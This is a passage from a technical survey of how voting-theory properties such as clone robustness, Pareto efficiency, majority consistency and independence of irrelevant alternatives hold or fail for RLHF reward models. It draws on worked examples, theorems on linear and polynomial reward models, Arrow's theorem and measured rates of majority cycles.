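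where the first sum runs over pairs of responses and the second over single responses. The second sum, with λ above zero, keeps the scores from growing without limit.

Suppose the response space is a square with sides of length 1, with responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its near-duplicate have a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone.

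The main theorem is that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, provided there is a limit to how fast each annotator's valuation can change with distance in the embedding. The core of the proof is that splitting a response into two identical copies, which share its weight, leaves all the scores unchanged. If the copies differ slightly, the weights and preferences change slightly, and the scores change by at most a multiple of the square root of the distance between the copies.

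Weighted training still ranks responses by a kind of Borda score, in which each opponent counts according to its weight. In the Paris example, if food and restaurants together have a weight of one third, romance returns to first place no matter how that weight is split between them. When the responses are spread evenly through the space, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same result as ordinary training.

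Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They also instructed the model to simulate annotators with the same mix of tastes as in the table. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons covered romance, art and food, and another of the same size added restaurants. Ordinary training gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, as the Borda scores predict. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the original three topics stayed roughly the same.

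The experiment shows that the reversal can occur with neural networks and generated text, even though each response appeared in only one comparison. The researchers did not measure how common such reversals are. They created the groups by asking for a particular focus, and they note that a plain request to describe Paris might produce more balanced answers. They compared only the reward models and did not train a language model on the scores.

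### What counts as similar

The guarantee depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the response space. In the Paris experiment, the researchers first used a cube that may have included many points that matched no sensible answer. They then tried a region closer to the observed responses, and romance still ranked first.

The choice of embedding could matter more. "The drug is safe during pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe during pregnancy" differ by one word, so an embedding might place them close together, although annotators would judge them very differently. It might also place a short answer far from a long one that makes the same point. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, under this method, developers have to specify when responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

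This choice can even determine which of two distinct answers wins. In the colour example, whether red or blue wins depends on the size of green's region in the response space, just as it depended on green's sampling frequency under the ordinary loss. A developer can at least inspect the embedding and fix it before collecting any votes.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the weights because two very similar responses can receive very different ones. In the square, the response at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.025 and its near-duplicate 0.395. As the near-duplicate moves closer, the weight at (1, 1) shrinks towards zero, but when the two points coincide, they suddenly share their weight equally. This hardly affects the scores when data is plentiful, since annotators treat the two responses alike, but with little data the result could depend heavily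 on a few comparisons involving the response with the larger weight.

Their alternative, which they developed mainly for combining the tasks in AI benchmarks, draws a ball of fixed radius around each item. It splits the weight of each point in the balls equally among the items whose balls contain that point, so close neighbours get similar weights. They also show that any weighting that treats symmetrically placed items equally and keeps a group's total weight nearly fixed when near-duplicates join must sometimes give close neighbours very different weights. Their method therefore guarantees stable weights only for items some distance from the new one, and the user must still supply a measure of distance.

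### How much of IIA to keep

Even people who disagree about the colour example should be able to accept clone robustness. A defender of Borda can argue that green's place in the rankings shows something about how annotators feel about red and blue, but a second wording of "green" adds nothing to that. Clone robustness also protects against attempts to influence training by flooding the dataset with versions of one answer. It needs only a change to the ordinary loss, whereas Arrow's theorem rules out full IIA in combination with other basic properties. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) lists independence of clones alongside Condorcet consistency among the properties to weigh when choosing a voting rule.

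Robustness to clones is only a small part of IIA, however, and how small depends on the definition of a clone. Red and green in the colour example are clones by Tideman's definition, because no annotator ranks blue between them, so independence of clones would require blue to win. The definition based on distance does not require this, since red and green are different answers and every annotator prefers red to green. Choosing another voting rule does not solve the problem of paraphrases either. Halpern and colleagues note that even maximal lotteries, which exact copies do not affect, can change when someone adds a near-copy.

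Some form of clone robustness is nevertheless worth keeping for language models, because without it majority consistency can fail to apply. If 60% of annotators prefer cats but divide their first places between "cat" and "feline" so that neither response has a majority, a rule can pick "dog" without violating the property. Someone has to decide which responses count as the same answer before a developer can check whether the majority's favourite wins.

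## A response that everyone prefers can receive the lower reward

All five annotators in the colour example prefer red to green, and the reward model scores red above green. When each response can take any score, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Suppose every annotator prefers a to b. Anyone who prefers b to a third response must also prefer a to that response, so a wins at least as many comparisons with other responses as b does. It also wins every comparison with b, so its Borda score is higher, and therefore so is its reward. Bradley-Terry training with free scores thus satisfies Pareto efficiency, however often each response appears in the data.

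A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes every score with a single function instead of storing a separate score for each response. Changing the parameters to raise one response's score therefore usually changes other scores too. Ge and colleagues prove that this can violate Pareto efficiency.

### Scores computed from features

Their *linear social choice model* describes each response a by a list of k numbers, its features x(a). The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

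r(a) = θ₁·x₁(a) + … + θₖ·xₖ(a),

and training chooses the weights θ. This corresponds to a reward model that takes its features from a pretrained language model, keeps them fixed and trains only a final linear layer. Each annotator also has a list of weights, which produces their ranking.

The features limit which rankings are possible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so the other four orders are impossible. With k features and at most k + 1 responses, every ranking is possible unless the responses' feature vectors are affinely dependent, as three points on a line are. But a single reward model scores the responses to every prompt, so in practice there are far more responses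 than features.

A developer could still satisfy Pareto efficiency by copying any one annotator's weights, since every annotator's ranking comes from some list of weights. The failure that Ge and colleagues found occurs because training doesn't always choose weights that respect unanimous preferences.

### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

The theorem covers every method that chooses θ to minimise

L(θ) = Σ N(a, b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

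where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, N(a, b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b, and ℓ is a penalty that depends on how far the model scores b above a. Bradley-Terry training uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). Ge and colleagues prove that both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency fail if ℓ is strictly convex, or if it is convex and never decreases. (Convexity means that the slope of the penalty never falls as t grows.) They also require ℓ to fall below ℓ(0) somewhere, since otherwise setting all the weights to zero would be optimal. "Fail" here means that some set of responses and annotators produces a violation. The colour example already violates pairwise majority consistency with free scores, so for Bradley-Terry training the surprising part is the failure of Pareto efficiency.

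The proof starts with three responses that have two features each: A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). A majority of annotators rank them A-B-C and the rest rank them C-B-A. If the majority is two thirds, Bradley-Terry training sets θ to about (0.47, 0), so the reward depends only on the first feature.

Next, the proof adds a copy of each response. If the copies have the same features as the originals, every comparison between different responses occurs four times instead of once, and the best θ stays the same. Changing the copies' features slightly moves the best θ only slightly, so C′, the copy of C, can be placed where every annotator prefers it to C but the fitted weights give it a lower score. The table shows one such case, with two thirds of the annotators in the majority.

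| Response | Features | Majority's score, weights (1, 3) | Minority's score, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The fitted weights are about (0.42, 0.09). Scoring C′ above C while keeping A above B would require the second weight to be more than twice the first. B's lead over C would then be more than three times A's lead over B, although the annotators split two to one on both comparisons. Correcting the order of C and C′ would therefore worsen the fit on the other pairs enough to raise the total loss. If each response's score could be set independently, training could raise C′ without changing the other scores.

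Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the published proof contains a correctable error in the value of θ. The proof uses the weights (1, 1) to produce the majority's ranking, but these weights put C′ below C. A larger second weight, such as the 3 in the table, produces the intended ranking, so the theorem still holds.

### Why training gets a unanimous preference wrong

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) isolate the cause in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using an example with one annotator and three responses. The responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−d, d), and the annotator's weights are (e, 1), where e is between 0 and 1 and d is small. The reward model's weight vector must have length one, so training can choose only its direction.

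With e = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the annotator scores the responses 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers the third to the second. But the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when θ points about 0.055 radians, or 3 degrees, away from the first axis. The third response then scores about −0.09, below the second response's 0.

| Comparison | Prediction with the annotator's own direction | Prediction with the best fit |
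|---|---|---|
| First response over second | 61% | 73% |
| First response over third | 60% | 75% |
| Third response over second | 51% | 48% |

The annotator's own direction gets all three comparisons right, but with little confidence. The best fit gets one wrong and predicts the other two more confidently, which lowers the total loss from 1.68 to 1.34. The second and third responses have such similar features that no vector of length one can separate their scores by more than 0.14, so ordering them correctly does little to reduce the loss.

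The problem would disappear without the limit on the vector's length. Training could then keep the annotator's direction and make the vector a hundred times longer, which would bring every prediction close to 100%.

Ordinary training has no such fixed limit on the vector's length, but disagreement among annotators creates one. If two thirds of the annotators prefer a to b and one third prefer b to a, the loss penalises a large gap in either direction. Taken alone, this comparison has its lowest loss when a's reward exceeds b's by ln 2, or about 0.69. Longer vectors produce larger gaps, so if the disputed comparisons span the whole feature space, the vector can't grow without limit. Hollender and Kraiczy liken this to a finite budget. Comparisons that occur often or involve large feature differences have the most influence on how training allocates it. In the table of six responses, the only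 unanimous comparison is between C and C′, whose features differ very little, so it has almost no influence.

### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy first show that the problem remains when the weighted sum is replaced by a polynomial of fixed degree, which can also multiply features together and raise them to powers. For any degree m, they construct m(m + 1) + 2 responses with two features for which the best polynomial of that degree reverses a unanimous preference. The construction needs only three annotators, two who care only about the first feature and one who cares only about the second. They agree on only one pair of responses, which the reward model ranks incorrectly.

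The construction resembles the proof of Ge and colleagues. It starts with the two responses of the agreed pair at the same point and places the other responses so that −x₁ − x₂ is the only polynomial of its degree that gives the best possible scores. It then moves one response of the pair up slightly on both features. All three annotators now prefer that response to the other, but any polynomial close to −x₁ − x₂ gives it a lower score. Pairwise majority consistency also fails, because the two annotators with the same ranking are a majority.

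Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result about Pareto efficiency for small neural networks with one hidden layer of a fixed width of at least two. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to a threshold, and its output increases linearly above it. For every such width, Pareto efficiency can fail under some finite limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind language models, as long as their size is fixed.

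A polynomial of high enough degree can give any finite set of responses any scores, and then the argument for free scores applies again. Nasipuri and colleagues' summary of the polynomial result, that "enlarging the reward class does not help", is therefore too strong. The examples need more responses as the degree or width grows, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The theorems show that no fixed model size is safe for every set of responses, but a larger model can still be safe for a given set.

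### Data that covers every direction evenly

The problem could also come from the comparisons, since some have much more influence than others. For an annotator with linear preferences, the choice between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their features. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an idealised dataset in which the comparisons cover all directions evenly and every difference has the same length. They prove that linear rewards trained on this dataset with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, satisfy Pareto efficiency as long as at least two annotators' preferences point in different directions. The result also holds for pairs of responses that are not in the data.

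The proof uses the symmetry of this dataset. For a vector θ of a given length, each annotator's share of the loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's own direction, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose θ gets some unanimous preference wrong. Then some rotation brings θ closer to every annotator's direction at once. This lowers every annotator's share of the loss, so the original θ can't have been the best fit.

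The lengths may also vary, as long as they follow the same bounded distribution for every direction and every annotator. If they depend on the direction, Pareto efficiency can fail even when the directions are perfectly even, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with two weighted annotators. A developer can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss, which leaves every linear preference unchanged. In the example with one annotator, this moves the best fit from 3 degrees to just over 45 degrees, barely enough to rank the third response above the second. The directions are still a problem because two of the three comparisons point in almost the same direction.

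Achieving even coverage is harder. The developer would have to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones, and a reward model may use hundreds or thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a random sample would need.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data. Suppose 51% of annotators share one direction and 49% share another. The axiom requires θ to follow the larger group completely, and to switch to the other direction if a few people change sides. Training produces a direction in between. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the sudden switch is desirable, and a compromise seems easier to defend when the two groups are nearly equal. An earlier conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* stated more broadly that uniform data recovers "the axiomatic guarantees", but the November 2026 version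 establishes this only for Pareto efficiency.

### When the annotators are written principles

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the linear model suits constitutional training better than it suits a large crowd of people. In constitutional training, each written principle, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, can be treated as an annotator whose weight reflects how often the developer applies that principle.

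There are two reasons to prefer this reading. First, some research on language models suggests that concepts such as toxicity correspond roughly to directions in a model's internal features (the linear representation hypothesis). A person's overall taste is less likely to be so simple. Second, a handful of principles will often all agree. If annotators independently prefer the better of two responses 80% of the time, three of them will all agree on 52% of pairs, but fifty will all agree on only about one pair in 70,000.

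Under this reading, a violation of Pareto efficiency means that a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. If the majority's scores in the table of six responses measure helpfulness and the minority's scores measure harmlessness, then C′ is more helpful and more harmless than C but gets the lower reward. A developer could defend either choice as a tradeoff if helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, but C is worse by both of the standards that the developer chose.

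Hollender and Kraiczy also mention that when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, it reported models that were as helpful as those trained with ordinary RLHF and more harmless. This is evidence that the method works on average, but it could still rank some individual pairs of responses in the wrong order.

### How much the failure matters in practice

These theorems show that violations exist, but not how common they are. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. In ordinary RLHF, a developer would rarely know that a preference was unanimous, because only a few annotators see each pair.

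The rarity of unanimity is only a partial defence. If 5% of the annotators in the six-response example preferred C to C′, C′ would still receive the lower reward, because the data would support C′ even less than when everyone preferred it. Halpern and colleagues defend the study of unanimity on similar grounds, arguing that it is the strongest consensus annotators can express and that every standard voting rule respects it.

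Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often Bradley-Terry training reverses group preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements for groups of people to agree on. In each of 500 elections, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers used a general-purpose text encoder to turn each question and statement into 768 features, then fitted one linear reward to all 2,000 statements. Bradley-Terry training reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the non-unanimous majority preferences. A different way of fitting a linear reward to the same features reversed only 0.4% and 1.7%, so most of the errors came from the training objective rather than the features. The researchers tested the rewards on the same rankings they had used to fit them, so the results do not show how often either method would be wrong about new statements.

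The reversals in the worked examples are also small. C′ scores only 0.04 below C, so if the two start out equally likely, the language model ends up producing C′ about 4% less often than C when β is 1, and about 32% less often when β is 10. But responses with similar features can differ a lot in meaning, as the two statements about a drug's safety during pregnancy do. Everyone may agree on which of two such answers is right, yet training may give them nearly equal rewards because their features are so similar.

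The assumption of fixed features is a more serious limitation. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features together with the final layer, and describe the linear model as an analytically convenient special case. When the features can change, training can move C′ away from C and score it correctly. The network still has finitely many parameters, so the conjecture of Hollender and Kraiczy would apply, but nobody has proved it for networks of this kind. For large reward models, the theorems are therefore mainly a reason to test unanimous pairs instead of assuming that training ranks them correctly.

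### Limited features and preferences that no score can fit

Better features can help only with some of a reward model's errors. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a model which knows the exact share of annotators behind every preference, into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

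The embedding loss arises when responses that annotators judge differently have identical features. The agreement cost is the remaining error, including any caused by a conflict between the preferences and the requirement that each response have a single score.

The example has three responses with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The preferences form a Condorcet cycle in which each majority is two thirds of the annotators. If the reward model uses only the first feature, it has to give the first and third responses equal scores. If it uses both features, it can distinguish all three responses, but it still can't fit the preferences. In a Bradley-Terry model, the three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero, but fitting these preferences would require a sum of 3·ln 2, or about 2.08.

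In both cases, the model does best by giving all three responses the same score and predicting 50% for every pair. The excess loss is then 0.057 per comparison, which is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two features.

Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the embedding loss but expose more conflicts that no score can resolve. They tested this on simulated preferences and on real judgements of jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

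The division is useful, but the minimum at an intermediate number of features is weak evidence that developers should prefer poorer features. A model that receives additional features can ignore them, so the lowest loss it can reach on the same comparisons never goes up. The minimum therefore probably reflects how the researchers fitted the scores. Dong and colleagues also prove that training the features and the reward together can fail to find the best balance. Their proof concerns a repeated process in which the reward also changes which responses appear in the next round of data, so it does not show what happens when a developer trains once on a fixed dataset.

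Agreement cost can arise without a majority cycle. In the colour example, the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, but no scores match all three recorded shares. A reward model can also violate Pareto efficiency without any embedding loss. The two features in the six-response example distinguish every response, and a more flexible function of the same features could score C′ above C. For the three responses in the cycle, however, no function of any features can satisfy every majority, because two thirds of the annotators prefer some other response to whichever one scores highest.

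## Three annotators in a cycle: why the properties conflict

No rule that always selects a single winner can satisfy both majority consistency and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and an example with three annotators is enough to prove it.

| Annotator | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

This is the Condorcet cycle from the first section: majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

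Suppose the rule picks A. If the developer removes B, two of the three annotators prefer C to A, so a majority-consistent rule must pick C. The menu version of IIA forbids this, because removing B should not reverse the order of A and C. If the rule picks B, removing C makes A the majority's choice, and if it picks C, removing A makes B the majority's choice. Nash learning and maximal lotteries avoid naming a single winner by choosing among the responses at random.

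Arrow's version of independence also conflicts with majority consistency. If annotator 3 moved C from first place to last, annotators 1 and 3 would both rank A first, and a majority-consistent rule would have to place A above B. That move doesn't change anyone's order of A and B, so under Arrow's version the rule must also place A above B in the original profile. The same reasoning requires B above C and C above A, and no ranking can satisfy all three requirements.

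If every pair comes up equally often, standard training produces a tie among the three responses in the cycle because, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues note, their Borda scores are equal. The language model then keeps its starting probabilities.

This balance is fragile because the reward RLHF learns depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows with a similar cycle. If nobody compared A with C, a Bradley-Terry model could fit the data perfectly by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It would then predict that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, when only a third do. If the comparison between A and B were missing instead, the model would rank B first.

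### Why a reward model always imposes a ranking

A reward model gives each response a numerical score, so its ranking cannot contain a cycle. If r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C), however the model computes the scores.

Kaizhao Liu and colleagues prove the converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, showing that if there are no ties and no majority cycle, some set of scores agrees with the majority on every pair. The result covers any kind of reward model, because agreement requires only that the majority's preferred response score higher, by any amount.

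They also show that it is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three responses, and compare its second response with its last. If the last beats the second, removing the first response leaves a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction. If the second beats the last, then the first, second and last responses form a cycle of three.

Training may fail to find suitable scores even when they exist. The colour example contains no cycle, yet Bradley-Terry training puts red first because it fits the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions.

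### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem replaces majority consistency with a much weaker demand, Pareto efficiency, and still reaches an impossibility. It concerns rules that turn the rankings of a finite number of annotators into a collective ranking. With at least three responses, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- All profiles: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings the annotators might submit.
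- Transitive ranking: the result is a ranking, possibly with ties. If a is at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c.
- Pareto efficiency: if every annotator prefers a to b, the rule places a above b.
- Arrow's IIA: the collective order of a and b depends only on how each annotator orders a and b.
- No dictator: there is no annotator whose every preference the rule follows regardless of what the others prefer.

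The proof tracks which groups of annotators can force one option above another. A group can force a above b if the rule places a above b whenever everyone in the group prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a.

A group that can force the order of one pair can force the order of every pair. Suppose the group can force a above b, and that it ranks a, b, c while everyone else puts b above both a and c. The rule places a above b because the group forces it, and b above c because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it places a above c. The other annotators may order a and c either way, so by IIA the rule must place a above c whenever the whole group does. The group can also force c above b, by the same argument applied to a profile in which the group ranks c, a, b and everyone else puts both b and c above a. Repeating these two steps covers every pair.

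The second half of the proof uses the cycle. By Pareto efficiency, all the annotators together can force every pair. Suppose a group of two or more has this power, and split it into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks A-B-C, the second part B-C-A, and everyone outside the group C-A-B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the rule places B above C. If the rule also places A above C, the first part has forced this alone, since everyone else prefers C to A. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so B must be above A, and the second part has forced this alone, since everyone else prefers A to B. Either way, a smaller group can force a pair, and therefore every pair. We can keep splitting until one annotator remains, who is a dictator.

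Majority voting shows where the argument depends on transitivity. Any two of the three annotators can decide the order of a pair, but no single annotator can. The rule avoids dictatorship by producing a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, instead of a ranking.

Every way out of the theorem gives up at least one of its assumptions.

| Assumption given up | Example of a rule that keeps the others |
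|---|---|
| At least three responses | Majority vote between two responses |
| All profiles | Majority vote on each pair, when an odd number of annotators have preferences that follow a line |
| Transitive ranking | Majority vote on each pair, with cycles allowed |
| Pareto efficiency | A fixed ranking, such as shortest response first |
| Arrow's IIA | Borda count |
| No dictator | Copying one annotator's ranking |

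*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) instead classifies majority voting as a rule that doesn't cover all profiles, because it returns no ranking for a cyclic profile. This is only a different description of the same rule.

Giving up Pareto efficiency gains very little. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that if every response can end up above every other under some profile, a rule that meets the remaining conditions on profiles, transitivity and IIA must either follow one annotator or do the opposite of what that annotator prefers. (Liu and colleagues mention this result but leave out the second case.)

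Bradley-Terry training with free scores accepts any rankings, produces a transitive result, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that it violates Arrow's IIA, as it does in the colour example.

A developer who gives up IIA can still have both majority consistency and Pareto efficiency, so the theorem does not justify the choice of red over blue. Copeland's rule, for instance, ranks responses by how many others each one beats by a majority. A majority winner beats every other response, so it comes first. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and also everything that b beats, so a ranks higher. In the three-annotator cycle, all the responses tie.

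### Preferences that follow a line

Some kinds of disagreement cannot produce a cycle. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and each annotator has a favourite length and likes a response less the further it is from that length in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The same result holds for any other scale, such as political position or formality, as long as all the annotators' preferences are single-peaked on the same scale.

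Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well in this case. If we order an odd number of annotators by the position of their favourite responses, the middle annotator's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The middle annotator and everyone whose favourite is at least as long prefer it to any shorter response, and they make up more than half of the annotators. The same argument applies to any longer response. If we remove the winner and repeat the argument with the remaining responses, we get a complete ranking that agrees with every majority. Stanford's chapter adds that annotators gain nothing by misreporting their preferences under rules based on the median.

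No arrangement of the three responses on a line makes all three annotators' preferences single-peaked. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle response last. But annotator 1 ranks C last, annotator 2 ranks A last and annotator 3 ranks B last, so none of the responses can be in the middle.

Single-peaked preferences are one example of a Condorcet domain, which *Coxeter Condorcet domains* (2026) defines as a set of rankings that cannot produce a majority cycle, however many annotators hold each one. Any two rankings form such a set, because the larger group of annotators decides every disagreement, so a cycle requires at least three different rankings.

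With an odd number of annotators and single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority voting satisfies majority consistency, Pareto efficiency and both Arrow's and the menu version of IIA. But the developer has to use majority voting to benefit, because single-peaked preferences do not fix a method that ranks by Borda scores, as Bradley-Terry training does. The five annotators in the colour example already have single-peaked preferences, with green at one end of the line, red in the middle and blue at the other end. The middle annotator's favourite is blue, yet Bradley-Terry training selects red, and removing green changes the result.

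Many prompts may also not fit a single line. Some people want either a one-sentence answer or a thorough one and dislike anything in between. Responses also differ in several ways at once. If one annotator cares mostly about accuracy, another about tone and a third about brevity, their rankings can form a cycle. Even the linear model of preferences from the previous section allows this, because two features are enough to produce all three rankings in the cycle.

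### Maskin's weaker condition

Eric Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), proposes weakening IIA instead. Arrow's condition prevents spoilers, candidates who change the result by drawing support away from someone else. Maskin argues that the condition is stricter than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, and that it also stops a rule from responding to how strongly people feel.

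Under the weaker condition, if every annotator orders a and b the same way in two profiles, with the same number of responses between them, then the collective order of a and b must be the same in both profiles. A rule may therefore take into account how many responses an annotator ranks between a and b, but not which ones.

Borda count satisfies this weaker condition because an annotator who ranks a above b with k responses in between adds k + 1 points to a's lead over b, whatever those responses are. Maskin proves that Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition together with Arrow's other conditions, the conditions of May's theorem and a mild consistency requirement.

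This is a serious defence of methods that rank by Borda scores. In the colour example, two annotators rank green between red and blue, and Maskin's condition lets a rule treat this as a sign that they care more about the choice between those two colours. But the theorem also implies that no majority-consistent rule can satisfy all of Maskin's conditions, because Borda count can pass over a majority winner.

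The defence is weaker for RLHF than for elections, because uneven sampling gives some responses more influence on the Borda scores than others. In the two profiles compared below, the sample is 25% red, 25% blue, 40% green and 10% purple.

| Annotators | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | red, green, blue, purple | red, purple, blue, green |
| 3 | blue, red, green, purple | blue, red, green, purple |

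Every annotator orders red and blue the same way in both profiles and places the same number of colours between them. But red's weighted Borda score is 0.11 above blue's in the first profile and 0.01 below it in the second, because green is four times as common as purple. So standard training with uneven sampling violates even Maskin's condition. If all four colours were equally common, red would lead by 0.05 in both profiles.

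Maskin's condition also compares profiles over a fixed list of responses, so it gives no protection when a developer adds paraphrases of one.

### How often cycles arise in theory

The conflict would matter little if majority cycles almost never occurred. Liu and colleagues calculate the probability of a cycle under two assumptions about how rankings are generated.

In the simpler case, called impartial culture, every annotator independently draws a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. To extend this to n responses, Liu and colleagues divide the list into separate groups of three. Each group has its own 1-in-18 chance, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least

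1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋,

where ⌊n/3⌋ is the number of complete groups. The true probability is higher for longer lists, because a cycle can also involve responses from different groups.

| Responses | Minimum probability of a cycle with three annotators |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

With a fixed number of annotators, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the list grows. For three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the list, so a Condorcet winner is about a tenth as likely in a list a hundred times as long. For five, the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^(2/3).

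Impartial culture is unrealistic, since it assumes an annotator is as likely to prefer gibberish as a correct answer. Liu and colleagues also consider the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches one and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero.

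This result depends heavily on the fixed limit on how many times better one response can be than another. Suppose one response has 100 times the weight of every other. Each annotator prefers it to any particular rival 99% of the time, and the chance that at least two of three annotators prefer that rival is about 1 in 3,400. But if there are 10,000 rivals, about three of them will beat it on average. With the limit fixed, a long enough list will contain a response that beats the favourite by luck.

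Cycles can arise by chance because the panel is small. In a large population that follows the Luce model, the response with the higher weight wins every pair, so there are no majority cycles unless weights are equal. Dong and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, but the result depends on the number of responses growing. For a fixed list of responses with unequal weights, adding annotators makes cycles disappear.

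The proof for the Luce model also gives only a weak bound for realistic numbers of responses. With five annotators and a largest weight twice the smallest, the bound reaches 50% only at about 17 million responses. The true probability is surely much higher, but the theorem does not establish how much higher.

Another important assumption of both models is that every response is a fresh draw, so two paraphrases are as likely to end up far apart in someone's ranking as two unrelated responses with the same weights. Real annotators would usually rank paraphrases close together, so a list of 300 sampled responses may amount to only a few distinct answers. Liu and colleagues caution that, in practice, annotators usually rank only a few responses.

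Frequent cycles limit some majority properties more than others. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that a single cycle anywhere removes every constraint imposed by pairwise majority consistency. Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, this property would almost never apply to a long list of responses. Majority consistency and Condorcet consistency still apply when the cycle is among weaker responses.

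### Counts from real rankings

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often cycles occur when people judge the output of AI models. Two panels of five professional designers ranked graphic designs from four image generators. One panel judged five criteria and the other four, with 80 prompts per criterion. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew four items and five people from three older datasets, and also calculated how often random rankings would produce a cycle.

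| What people ranked | Share of cases with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated graphic designs (TASTE) | 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion |
| AI-generated photo-style images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| Types of sushi (Sushi) | 10.7% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Across all nine criteria, 84 of the 720 design prompts (about 12%) produced a cycle. Judgements were most consistent on whether a design rendered the requested text correctly, which is close to a question of fact. For overall preference, the cycle rate was 15% in both panels.

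These rates are well below the rate for random rankings, but they are not negligible. Differences between the criteria are uncertain because each has only 80 prompts, and only four of the nine rates are individually clearly below 21.1%. The panel had only five people, so some of the cycles may also be due to chance and would not appear with a larger group of designers.

The low cycle rates don't rule out factions, groups of designers with consistent but incompatible tastes, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that they do. Two factions with opposite rankings never produce a cycle, because the larger one wins every pair. A panel can therefore have a low cycle rate even if it is split about evenly between them.

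The cycle rates also overstate how often a Condorcet winner is missing, because a prompt can have both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Five annotators cannot tie on a pair, so any prompt without a Condorcet winner must have a cycle. At most 15% of the prompts for any criterion can therefore have lacked a Condorcet winner.

None of these datasets contains text written by a language model. Results may differ for such text, particularly with open-ended prompts, where responses can vary in many ways at once. The designers also ranked only four outputs per prompt, so their results cannot show how quickly cycles become more common as lists get longer.

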